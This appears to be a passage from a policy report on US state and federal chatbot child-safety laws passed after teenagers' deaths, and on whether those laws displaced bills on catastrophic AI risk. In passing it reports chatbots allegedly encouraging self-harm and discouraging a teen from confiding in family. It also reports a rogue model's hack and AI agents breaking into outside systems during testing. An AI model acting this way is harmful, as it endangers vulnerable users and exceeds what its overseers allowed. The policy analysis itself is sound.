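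In February 2026, the movement's Lost Screen Memorial in Los Angeles showed pictures of 50 dead children on giant smartphones. A photo caption in Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) attributes all 50 deaths to "online harm." That label is too broad to count as a single cause, so the memorial commemorates the children but does less to show which product or feature was dangerous.

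Some of the same people and groups worked on both campaigns. The Social Media Victims Law Center helped bring several of the lawsuits against OpenAI. Lori Schott, who blames social media for her daughter's death, testified with Montoya in Colorado. Mothers Against Media Addiction, whose name resembles MADD's, supported the California bill that the Raines wanted.

Chatbot campaigners therefore had remedies ready, including parental controls, time limits and restrictions on notifications. These are ways to reduce compulsive use, but they do less to address the Raines' main complaint, which is about what ChatGPT wrote to their son.

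### California's first law

Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243, a California chatbot bill, in January 2025, three months before Adam Raine died. Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* reports that the bill drew more attention after Raine's death and after news of internal Meta documents about "romantic" chats with children.

Garcia campaigned for the bill from early on. She held a press conference with Senator Steve Padilla and testified at several hearings, according to his office's *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*. In August, after learning about Adam Raine, Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature. The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 1 and the Senate 33 to 3, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October.

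The law took effect in January 2026. It covers AI systems that respond in a humanlike way and can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. That can include ChatGPT, but not customer service bots, video game characters or stand-alone voice assistants. It has six main provisions:

- **Disclosure.** If a reasonable person might think the chatbot was human, the company must make clear that it is not.
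- **Suicide protocol.** A company may not offer a companion chatbot unless it has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the company must publish it.
- **Known minors.** If a company knows that a user is under 18, it must tell them they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit material.
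- **Warning.** Companies must warn users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.
- **Reports.** From July 2027, companies must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. The reports may not identify users, so researchers will not be able to match them to death records.
- **Lawsuits.** Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

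After Newsom signed the law, Garcia said that companion chatbots would no longer be able to talk to children about suicide. That overstates what the law does, because a company can have a protocol and its chatbot can still fail. But the law does address a problem in her son's case, since Padilla's office says that Sewell's chatbot did not give him the resources he needed when he told it he was struggling.

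It is less clear that SB 243 would have helped Adam Raine. OpenAI says ChatGPT repeatedly told him to seek help, so it might have met the law's referral requirement while still giving him the dangerous responses his parents describe.

### The bill Newsom vetoed

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan had proposed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have prohibited companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 if the chatbot was "foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behavior, including encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating, having sexual conversations, and putting a child's beliefs or wishes ahead of facts or safety. Common Sense Media, which sponsored the bill, cited both Adam and Sewell, according to the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

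Technology companies' trade groups replied that no general-purpose chatbot could comply without excluding all minors. Ordinary weight-loss advice, for example, might encourage a child with an eating disorder, which the chatbot would not know about unless the child mentioned it. Newsom vetoed the bill because he thought it might unintentionally lead to a total ban. He called the behavior it targeted "abhorrent" but wrote of "a handful of disturbing instances."

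The trade groups had a point, because almost any chatbot is foreseeably capable of saying something harmful. A chatbot can answer the same question in different ways, and nobody can test every possible conversation. Supporters could reply that this is a reason to keep children away from chatbots. Which side is right depends largely on how often serious harm happens, which nobody can determine from the lists of deaths. Bauer-Kahan later said that Adam's death was "not an edge case; it is a warning," in a statement from the Office of Assemblymember Wicks (2026).

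Connecticut has since passed a law much like the one Newsom vetoed. It takes effect in 2027 and may show whether companies make their chatbots safer or just bar minors from using them.

### Adam's Law

In early 2026, Common Sense Media joined OpenAI, the company the Raines were suing, to propose a ballot measure on chatbots. Other child-safety groups objected to a company helping to write its own rules, and the partners dropped the measure. Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks then used the measure's framework in a new bill, SB 1119.

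The Raines were still publicly calling for protections in late August, CBS News reported in *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death* (2026). The legislature gave the bill final approval on August 31. The Senate voted 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. It quotes the Raines calling the bill "a serious and much needed step forward." Newsom signed the bill on September 10, along with 12 others on children's online safety. OpenAI supported the bill, Lecher reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026).

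The law's official name is Adam's Law. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text, which includes these requirements:

- Companies must find out whether a user is a child, mainly from an age range that parents set on the device, or else treat every user as a child.
- They must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, and take reasonable steps to reduce them.
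- Unless a parent changes the settings, a child can chat for no more than one hour at a time and two hours a day. Notifications and most long-term memory must be off.
- Companies must take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm, expressing romantic interest in a child, encouraging emotional reliance, or discouraging a child from telling an adult about a problem.
- Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue over actual harm from some violations.

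Most of these rules take effect in July 2027. They fit the Raines' allegations much better than SB 243 did, because they cover what a chatbot says as well as whether it gives a crisis number. The Raines allege, for example, that ChatGPT discouraged Adam from seeking help from his family.

When a company finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the law requires it either to notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or to give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. A company that chooses the crisis line need not tell the parent at that point. It must notify a parent, if practicable, once it knows from the conversations that the child has seriously self-harmed or died. The law is therefore weaker on alerting parents than some descriptions suggest, such as Lecher's statement that companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

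The version the Assembly committee analyzed in July would have required companies to notify linked parents within 12 hours of detecting a substantial risk. Legislators also changed the independent audits from every year to every two years, starting by 2029, and exempted companies with annual revenue under $500 million until 2032. The exemption probably covers some of the smaller companies that specialize in companion chatbots. Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group that supported stronger rules, had also asked for audits every two years, so the changes cannot all be attributed to industry alone.

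Adam's Law may also leave a gap in protection. It deletes SB 243's rules for known minors, apparently from January 2027, six months before most of the new rules begin. However, the suicide protocol stays in force.

Most of the new law's protections are for children, and the best-known victims in the California campaign were teenagers. Oakland Privacy wanted the bill to cover all users.

### Counting the bills

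*2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) counts 98 chatbot bills in 34 states and three in Congress as of March 18, 2026. It covers only bills that explicitly define or target chatbots, including mental health chatbots.

*States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* (Tulfo and Liu, 2026) cites a much larger figure from the National Conference of State Legislatures, which counted 464 bills in 49 states and the District of Columbia. This count starts in 2025 and also includes bills about AI in health care, many of which may have nothing to do with the deaths. Both sources say well-publicized cases helped prompt the legislation, but neither estimates how many bills legislators would have introduced without them.

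Federal politics also helped. The Trump administration has discouraged state regulation of AI but asked Congress not to override state laws on child safety. Both Republican and Democratic states have since passed chatbot laws, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026).

All twelve state laws that Tobey and colleagues compare require chatbots to disclose that they are AI and require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Ten have extra rules for minors. The details differ considerably. Oregon requires companies to use clinical best practices when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral, while most of the laws give little detail on what good care involves.

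### Carve-outs

Grieving parents can persuade legislators to act, but other people usually write the bills. NPR found that technology companies had contributed heavily to many of the state bills, and that some of the resulting laws exempt most of the popular chatbots. Many of the bills follow SB 243, which consumer advocates regard as friendly to industry.

In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All six resembled a new Oregon law but were easier on companies in some ways. Five exempted chatbots inside a larger service, which could cover Meta's and Google's chatbots. The bills also limited lawsuits, in some cases by allowing only the state attorney general to enforce the rules. Their protections for children applied only if the company had fairly clear knowledge that a user was a minor. In Arizona, the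 user also had to have an account.

Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and at a hearing in Hawaii its representative suggested changes to the text. Google did not respond to Transformer's questions. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said it had not seen a model bill.

Limits on lawsuits were common elsewhere too. Gluck and Fryc list ten pending state bills that had passed at least one chamber by March 18. Seven left enforcement entirely to the attorney general, who may not have the staff to bring many cases. Lawsuits have been one of the main ways the public has learned what chatbots said to children, so limiting them could leave legislators with less evidence later.

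Advocates also write model bills, so similar wording doesn't prove that companies have captured the process. The Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill* would treat chatbots as products, as the law already treats a charger that starts a fire, and more than 70 organizations have endorsed it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (2026), which helped write the bill, says the drafters borrowed from existing laws and tried to make it survive constitutional challenges.

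A better test is whether a law exempts products that have hurt people. The exemption for chatbots inside larger services would not have covered those in the three families' cases, since ChatGPT and Character.AI are standalone services. But it might cover chatbots like the Meta persona in the New Jersey case.

By September, all of the six states except Arizona had passed companion chatbot laws. Legislators amended some of the bills, so the final laws may not have every weakness that Transformer found.

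### A mother against her state's bill

Montoya had gone to Colorado lawmakers hoping to help design a law to make chatbots safer for minors, but she ended up fighting the one they passed, House Bill 1263. It requires chatbots to tell users regularly that they are AI and to refer suicidal users to a crisis service. Companies must also take measures to prevent emotional dependence.

Supporters cited two other families' losses. Colorado Senate Democrats' *Bills to Establish Guardrails for AI Chatbots, AI in Healthcare Pass Committee* describes the deaths of a 16-year-old and a 14-year-old, and the details match Adam's and Sewell's cases. Montoya, whose daughter had lived and died in Colorado, opposed the bill because it required some protections only if they were "technically feasible." She thought this would let companies decide what they had to do. She said companies that could not stop their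 products from exploiting children "need to keep them off the shelves."

Senator Kyle Mullica, who represents Montoya's district, spoke of Juliana's death when he proposed an amendment requiring chatbots to shut down sexual conversations. That amendment passed, but another addressing the "technically feasible" wording failed. The Senate approved the bill 24 to 11 in May 2026, and Montoya called for a veto, according to the Miami Herald's *Colorado Senate approves bill regulating AI chatbots* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on May 29.

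A parent who testified with her explains in *When “Child Safety” Protects Big Tech Instead* why some families thought the bill was worse than no bill. The parent writes that legislators promise to strengthen a weak law later, then say they have just dealt with the subject and cannot return to it for years. A weak standard might also help companies get lawsuits dismissed. The parent was angry that politicians used families' stories in speeches and campaign advertisements but did not include survivor parents in writing the bill.

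California is a counterexample to the first argument, since it replaced a modest law with a stronger one within a year. But Newsom had publicly promised another bill when he vetoed AB 1064, and the Raines kept up the pressure. The second argument is reasonable, because a company could tell a jury that it had met the state's standard. Adam's Law reduces this risk by stating that companies still have their duties under other laws.

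Rules that Colorado's attorney general proposed in August may partly answer Montoya's objection. The criteria would include whether effective safeguards were available and whether the company had tested its chatbot, monitored it and fixed problems. A company could not simply declare a protection infeasible. The proposal was still open for public comment until late October.

### Rival bills in Congress

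After the September 2025 hearing, Senator Hawley led a bipartisan bill, the GUARD Act, with Senator Richard Blumenthal. Tulfo and Liu describe it as a ban on AI companions that simulate relationships with minors. It would also require age verification and create criminal penalties for companies that expose minors to sexually explicit chatbots. Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* describes a broader ban on chatbots interacting with anyone under 18. That ban would also cover a teenager who uses a chatbot only for homework.

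In April 2026, Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced a milder alternative, the CHATBOT Act. It would require family accounts that let parents control how their children use chatbots, and OpenAI approved of the approach. The Raines, Garcia and another mother, Mandi Furniss, supported the GUARD Act in a letter to the leaders of two Senate committees, which hundreds of other people also signed. Without naming the Cruz–Schatz bill, they criticized proposals that "place most of the burdens on kids and parents." They attended the Judiciary Committee's meeting that week, and the committee approved the GUARD Act unanimously.

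The House instead passed the KIDS Act, a package of online safety measures, on June 29 by 267 to 117. The bill needed two-thirds of the votes cast, or 256. It would require parental controls for chatbots and "reasonable policies" against certain harms on online platforms. States could still pass stricter laws. Supporters of the Kids Online Safety Act objected that the House had left out that act's duty of care.

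On August 5, the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved the Kids Online Safety Act, according to *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (Hagen, 2026). The act was one of four child-safety bills the committee advanced that day, some of which deal with chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless."

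In September, Senate negotiators were working on a broader AI bill that had its own duty of care and would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In October, a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers, as Law360 reported in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The full Senate does not appear to have voted on any of the main chatbot or child-safety bills by early December.

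The families got legislators' attention. Two committees voted unanimously for bills that the families or their allies wanted. But legislators who agree that something must be done can still disagree about whether to ban a product, regulate its design or give parents more controls.

### Age checks, free speech and lost benefits

A law that protects only children requires companies to work out who is a child. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, warns that the KIDS Act would push companies to check driver's licenses or passports, scan faces, or estimate age from people's online activity. The bill does not explicitly require age verification, but a company that misjudged a user's age could face legal action. Adults who want to discuss something private with a chatbot might have to identify themselves first.

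California's approach reduces this problem. A parent sets the child's age range when configuring a phone or computer, and the device sends only that range to the app. This reveals much less than a passport, but it depends on whether parents set it up correctly and whether children use somebody else's device. The GUARD Act's age verification would probably be harder to evade and more intrusive.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, objects that the First Amendment does not let the government redesign the places where people communicate. That argument is strongest for social media, where people talk to each other. The California committee's staff argued that a chatbot's words are different because no human chose them. They cited Cass Sunstein, who thinks that AI has no free speech rights of its own but that restrictions on it might still violate people's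 rights. The ruling in Garcia's case supports the staff's view, but it came from one trial judge and concerned a company's liability, not an age check that affects every user.

Opponents also worry about what children would lose. The Chamber of Progress says the GUARD Act defines chatbots so broadly that it could keep young people from using AI tutors and language-learning tools. Some teenagers would also lose a source of comfort.

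The parents respond that companies should be responsible for making a product safe before giving it to children. Gaia Bernstein, a law professor at Seton Hall, makes a similar argument for recalls, even if they take useful products off the market for a time. This rule is reasonable for a toy that might choke a child, because little is lost without the toy. It is harder to apply to a chatbot that may endanger some children and help others, because nobody knows which group is larger.

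The objection about lost benefits is much stronger against a ban than against rules on what a chatbot may say. A child loses nothing valuable when a company stops its chatbot from expressing romantic interest or telling the child to keep secrets from adults. Time limits are a harder case. Adam's Law sets a one-hour limit with no explicit exception for a child in crisis, so a company that applied it mechanically could cut off a child who was asking for help.

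## Have chatbot deaths displaced laws on catastrophic AI risk?

If chatbot deaths have drawn legislators away from catastrophic risk, frontier AI bills should stall, lose their strongest provisions, or be dropped by negotiators in exchange for protections for children as child-safety bills advance. Displacement is a poor explanation if both kinds of bill advance together, or if frontier AI bills fail for reasons unrelated to children.

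### The state laws on frontier AI

The first big defeat for a law on catastrophic AI risk came too early for chatbot deaths to have caused it. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that covered AI models costing more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm," such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, arguing that a law based on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

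Megan Garcia filed her lawsuit about three weeks later, and few Americans had heard of her son before then, so no bereaved parents were competing with SB 1047 for Newsom's attention. He may still have preferred to regulate harms that people could already see. He had signed 17 other AI bills in the previous month, several of them about deepfakes.

Wiener returned in 2025 with a milder bill, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so separate suicides could not meet the definition, however many there were.

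Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year to the day after his veto. By then Garcia had been campaigning for months, and the Raines' lawsuit had been national news for about five weeks. Two weeks later he signed SB 243, a modest chatbot bill, and vetoed the stricter AB 1064. So when the teenagers' deaths were getting the most attention in California, the state enacted its first law on catastrophic AI risk and rejected the bill that child-safety groups most wanted.

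New York's RAISE Act is a stronger candidate for displacement by chatbot deaths, because it was weakened while they were in the news. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. But the changes can be explained without the deaths, because technology companies had lobbied hard against the original and SB 53 gave Hochul a milder text to copy.

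Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which added outside audits. The table compares the four bills. Details of the three laws come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

| Bill | Outcome | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Outside audits | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed, September 2024 | 72 hours | Yes | 30 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training |
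| SB 53, California | Signed, September 2025 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York | Signed, December 2025 | 72 hours | No | $3 million for repeat violations |
| SB 315, Illinois | Enacted, 2026 | 72 hours | Yes | $3 million for repeat violations |

The laws that passed mainly require companies to explain what they are doing, while SB 1047 would have forbidden some releases. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the center-right American Enterprise Institute, defends mandatory transparency as the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

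### Comparing the counts

By September 2026, twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws and three had passed frontier AI laws. The gap in Congress was much smaller. The Future of Privacy Forum listed five major federal chatbot bills in June. By the end of July, members of Congress had introduced at least four bills on the dangers of advanced AI, covering whistleblowers, testing, audits and emergency shutdowns.

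The state numbers are consistent with displacement, but also with other explanations. One is that a chatbot law is easier to write and enforce than a law on catastrophic risk. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, doubts that Illinois has the staff to run a complex auditing program for technology companies based in other states. Bullock thinks the federal government has far more capacity for this kind of work, and legislators in smaller states may have reached the same conclusion.

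One state's frontier AI law also does more for people in other states than one state's chatbot law does. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and a safety plan that one of them publishes for California covers the same model that people use in Ohio. A chatbot company can more easily vary its warnings and time limits by state. Because California has a frontier law, other states therefore have less need to pass their own.

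### The 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Ted Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee rewrote this moratorium as a condition on federal funding. The committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* said states could keep "tech-neutral" laws, including those on child online safety. But a law written specifically for chatbots is not tech-neutral, and the moratorium threatened both SB 243 and SB 53, which were still before California's legislature.

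Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with more exemptions, then abandoned it because she thought it could still let technology companies exploit children. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium. ParentsSOS, a group of bereaved parents, called the result a victory for children.

The moratorium's defeat was just as much a victory for people who wanted laws on catastrophic risk as for the parents who had opposed it. Three months later Newsom signed SB 53, which the moratorium would probably have made unenforceable or very costly for the state. The parents weren't solely responsible for the defeat, since governors, state attorneys general and musicians worried about AI imitations of their voices had also opposed the moratorium. But concern for children gave senators of both parties an easily explained reason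 to protect state AI laws in general, which helped protect laws on frontier AI too.

Supporters of preemption, a federal override of state laws, tried again that autumn to add it to the annual defense bill. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that they failed and quotes Senate majority leader John Thune as saying that both sides were "kind of dug in."

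Some child-safety groups have gone beyond defending state laws and sought federal rules for frontier AI. In September 2026, 20 organizations sent Senate leaders a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The signatories included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute, which work on catastrophic risk, and Common Sense Media, which had sponsored the chatbot bill Newsom vetoed. They asked for binding federal standards, compulsory independent audits and no federal override of stronger state laws as the minimum for a law on frontier AI. The letter listed "additional child chatbot safety requirements" among other measures that deserved attention. Common Sense Media thus signed a letter that ranked its own main cause second. ParentsSOS did not sign, so the letter is better evidence about professional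 advocates than about bereaved families.

### Sparing the children's laws

This alliance is strongest when both sides stand to lose their state laws. In December 2025, days after Congress dropped preemption from the defense bill, President Trump signed an executive order that threatened to split the alliance. He told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws conflicting with his policy but exempt lawful state protections for children. The White House kept that exemption in its 2026 proposals to Congress.

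If Congress passed a law along those lines, SB 243 would probably survive, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act probably would not. Parents would have less reason to fight the federal law, and senators could vote for it without appearing to abandon children. This is a plausible way for visible victims of one risk to hurt the prospects of laws against risks without visible victims.

But the exemption for children's laws does not itself weaken the frontier laws, because without it the proposal would override both. The exemption harms the frontier laws only if it helps the proposal pass, and Congress has not passed it.

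### The offer of June 2026

The White House had earlier exempted protections for children from preemption, and in June 2026 it offered new ones. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) describes negotiations with senators over a package that would block state AI laws for three years. In return, Congress would pass the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal age-verification requirement and the NO FAKES Act, which covers unauthorized digital copies of a person's voice and likeness. Blackburn was leading the drafting. When she abandoned the moratorium a year earlier, she had said that Congress should pass laws like the Kids Online Safety Act before it stopped the states from acting.

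Each group would have come out of the deal differently:

- Parents who had campaigned since 2022 would have won the duty of care they wanted from social media companies.
- Performers would have gained control over AI imitations of themselves.
- AI companies would have had three years with fewer state rules.
- People worried about catastrophic risk could have lost SB 53, the RAISE Act and any stronger state law due to take effect before mid-2029. Nothing in the reported terms would have replaced them.

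State chatbot laws might have gone either way, depending on how the final text worded any exemptions.

The White House's offer of protections for children in exchange for removing state AI laws, including those on catastrophic risk, is the clearest attempt at displacement on record. However, the offer did not depend on the chatbot deaths, because the Kids Online Safety Act began as a response to social media.

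The talks continued into July. *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (Duball, 2026) reports that Trump met with Republican senators on July 20 about a package that included the Kids Online Safety Act. The next day Cruz said he intended to take up Blackburn's children's bill if she introduced it with narrow preemption language, according to the insurance trade group NAMIC (2026). Congress had not passed any such package by early December.

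### A postponed vote

The best evidence that children's bills delayed a bill on catastrophic risk comes from Cruz's committee. On May 12, 2026, parents rallied at the Capitol for the Kids Online Safety Act, and Cruz promised them that his committee would advance it along with other children's bills (The Washington Times, 2026). He later canceled a committee session on AI legislation planned for before the August recess. Stan reports that he wanted to focus on child safety instead. The legislative news service Legis1 describes a deliberate strategy of putting children's bills first and leaving broader AI regulation until after the recess.

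The Senate Commerce Committee approved four children's bills on August 5, according to its *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*: the Kids Online Safety Act, the CHATBOT Act, a bill on young people's privacy when they use AI, and a bill on AI toys.

After parents asked for a vote, the chairman promised one and put off other AI legislation to hold it. Time was also short. By Duball's count, the House and Senate had only 33 shared working days left in the year on July 21. McDaniel (2026) reported in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* that the House recessed in September until after the midterm elections without acting on AI.

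The delay probably did not stop the catastrophic-risk bill from becoming law. Even after a summer of alarming news about AI had pushed them toward agreement, the senators negotiating the bill had not published any text by mid-September and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests. They would have had less reason to agree at a committee session in July, before much of that news. The children's bills that went first have not become law either.

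### The Great American AI Act

The June offer would have traded frontier AI laws for child safety. A draft bill published the same month, the Great American AI Act, might have done roughly the reverse. The bill, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would have created federal rules on catastrophic risk and overridden some state laws, possibly including laws on chatbots.

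The draft borrows much of its text from SB 53 but goes further. Its main duties for frontier developers are:

- **Plans and reports.** The largest companies would publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and review them every year. Every frontier developer would publish a safety report with each new model.
- **Incidents.** Companies would report serious safety incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests AI models, within 15 days, or 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
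- **Audits.** Within a year of the law's passage, and every six months after that, the largest companies would hire a federally licensed auditor to judge whether their precautions were adequate.
- **Fines.** Violations would cost up to $1 million a day, so one that lasted a month could cost $30 million.

The draft would also authorize $100 million a year for the federal office. Unlike the state laws, it does not require the deaths or damage in a catastrophe to come from a single incident, so it might cover harm that builds up over time.

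In exchange, for three years states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. They could still regulate what happens after a company releases a model.

More than 130 groups objected to the bipartisan AI bill. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes opposition from industry, civil society and labor. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), one safety group thought the bill did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI." A commission of House Democrats also found it inadequate.

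Bullock calls it the best federal plan for frontier AI safety so far, but thinks it would do more harm than good unless Congress changed it. He favors repairing it because he thinks AI might create very serious national security problems within ten years, and perhaps within two. He argues that only the federal government could handle such an emergency, and that it can't build the necessary expertise in a few months, so it should start now, even with an imperfect law.

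His argument is most convincing on audits. Under Illinois's law, AI companies choose and pay their auditors, who will be tempted to win business by being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors, set rules on conflicts of interest and revoke the licenses of auditors who approve everything. It could also set a minimum standard for safety plans. Bullock points out that xAI, Elon Musk's company, complies with California's law by publishing a plan that describes its precautions only in general terms.

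Much of this depends on who runs the program. The draft would give broad powers to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been skeptical of AI safety. Bullock admits this but thinks the legal powers would still be useful if the administration's views changed. He also wants the law to protect employees who report serious dangers that don't break any law, and to specify what happens when an auditor finds a company's precautions inadequate.

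The hardest problem is deciding which state laws would survive. Bullock expects courts to look at what a law does as well as its wording. He cites a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from mistreated pigs. Federal law stopped states from regulating how slaughterhouses operated, and the court decided that the sales ban in effect did so. By the same reasoning, a state could not regulate how companies train AI models by banning the release of models trained in the wrong way.

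The draft could override some state laws that protect children. Bullock thinks it would almost certainly override a Texas law that, among other things, prohibits developing AI that impersonates a child while describing sexual conduct. He thinks it might also override chatbot laws like Idaho's, if companies could realistically comply only by changing how they train their models. The Future of Privacy Forum expects rules on how companies offer a chatbot to be less likely to be overridden than rules on how they design or test the model behind it.

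Under this reasoning, the time limits and crisis-line referrals in California's later Adam's Law would probably survive, because they concern a product already in use. The law's requirement to assess risks to children before release looks more vulnerable, because the draft's definition of development includes deciding before release whether a model is safe enough.

Bullock proposes overriding only the state laws that the federal rules would replace, those of California, New York and Illinois. He predicts that most AI safety groups, and opponents such as child-safety advocates, would then support the bill or at least stay neutral. He also calls it politically senseless to give up popular child-safety laws for a bill that does nothing for children.

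If Bullock is right, the movement for children's laws can hinder a catastrophic-risk bill even when nobody thinks one danger matters more than the other. The draft's broad preemption clause put the children's laws at risk, so their supporters had a good reason to oppose it. Sponsors can avoid this conflict by writing a narrower clause.

In July, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, a formal bill limited to advanced AI. It has similar requirements for audits, incident reports and risk assessments, and would set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

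### A model as a focusing event

Trahan, who had long supported stricter oversight of AI, wrote that a new AI model had persuaded her to back the draft even though it would override state laws. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organizations, because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure how much the ability to find them had improved in practice.

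Nobody had died, but the announcement fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event better than most of the chatbot deaths do, because it revealed a possible future harm to officials and the public at the same time. It also changed minds in a White House that had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI. In June Trump ordered a voluntary program for testing frontier models before release. On June 12 his administration used export controls to bar foreigners from Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class that Anthropic had just released to the public. Bullock writes that this in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from everyone. Anthropic has since released a newer version for general use.

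In July a House bill proposed letting the government shut down or restrict dangerous models. The bill followed what *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026, Washington Examiner) describes as a hack by a rogue OpenAI model. In September, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), companies disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside systems, including government websites, during testing. That month an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about human extinction, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down.

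Catastrophic risk had therefore reached the agenda without a count of victims, while the families were also getting plenty of attention. Some of the same politicians worked on both. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill to test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of human control in September 2025, less than two weeks after Hawley chaired the hearing with Garcia and Raine. The following month they introduced the GUARD Act, their bill on children and chatbots. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that a year later they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill.

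Relying on demonstrations can also skew attention, because some dangers are easier to demonstrate than others. A company can show that a model breaks into computers by letting it attack test systems and reporting the flaws it finds, but nobody can safely demonstrate that a model would help someone start a pandemic. If legislators respond mainly to what companies can show them, they may do more about cyberattacks than about biological weapons, even if biological weapons could kill far more people. In September, however, Cruz said he was working on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, so senators were at least discussing dangers that nobody had demonstrated.

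### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

Thune, Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, led the Senate talks in September. Their plan would require companies to design advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that companies were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The government could block the release of some unsafe models, and companies could challenge a block in court.

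Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by September 29. Republican senators had also blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills. The approaching election and disagreements over testing, federal power and state laws explain these failures better than competition from children's bills does.

The same day, the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on the safety of frontier models. Earlier that month, Trump had called AI safety warnings a "hoax." On December 3 the White House said that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due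 by January 31, 2027. The Great American AI Act would have required these measures, among others, and backed them with fines, which the accord lacks. The accord could lead to a law by making audits routine, or it could give Congress an excuse not to pass one.

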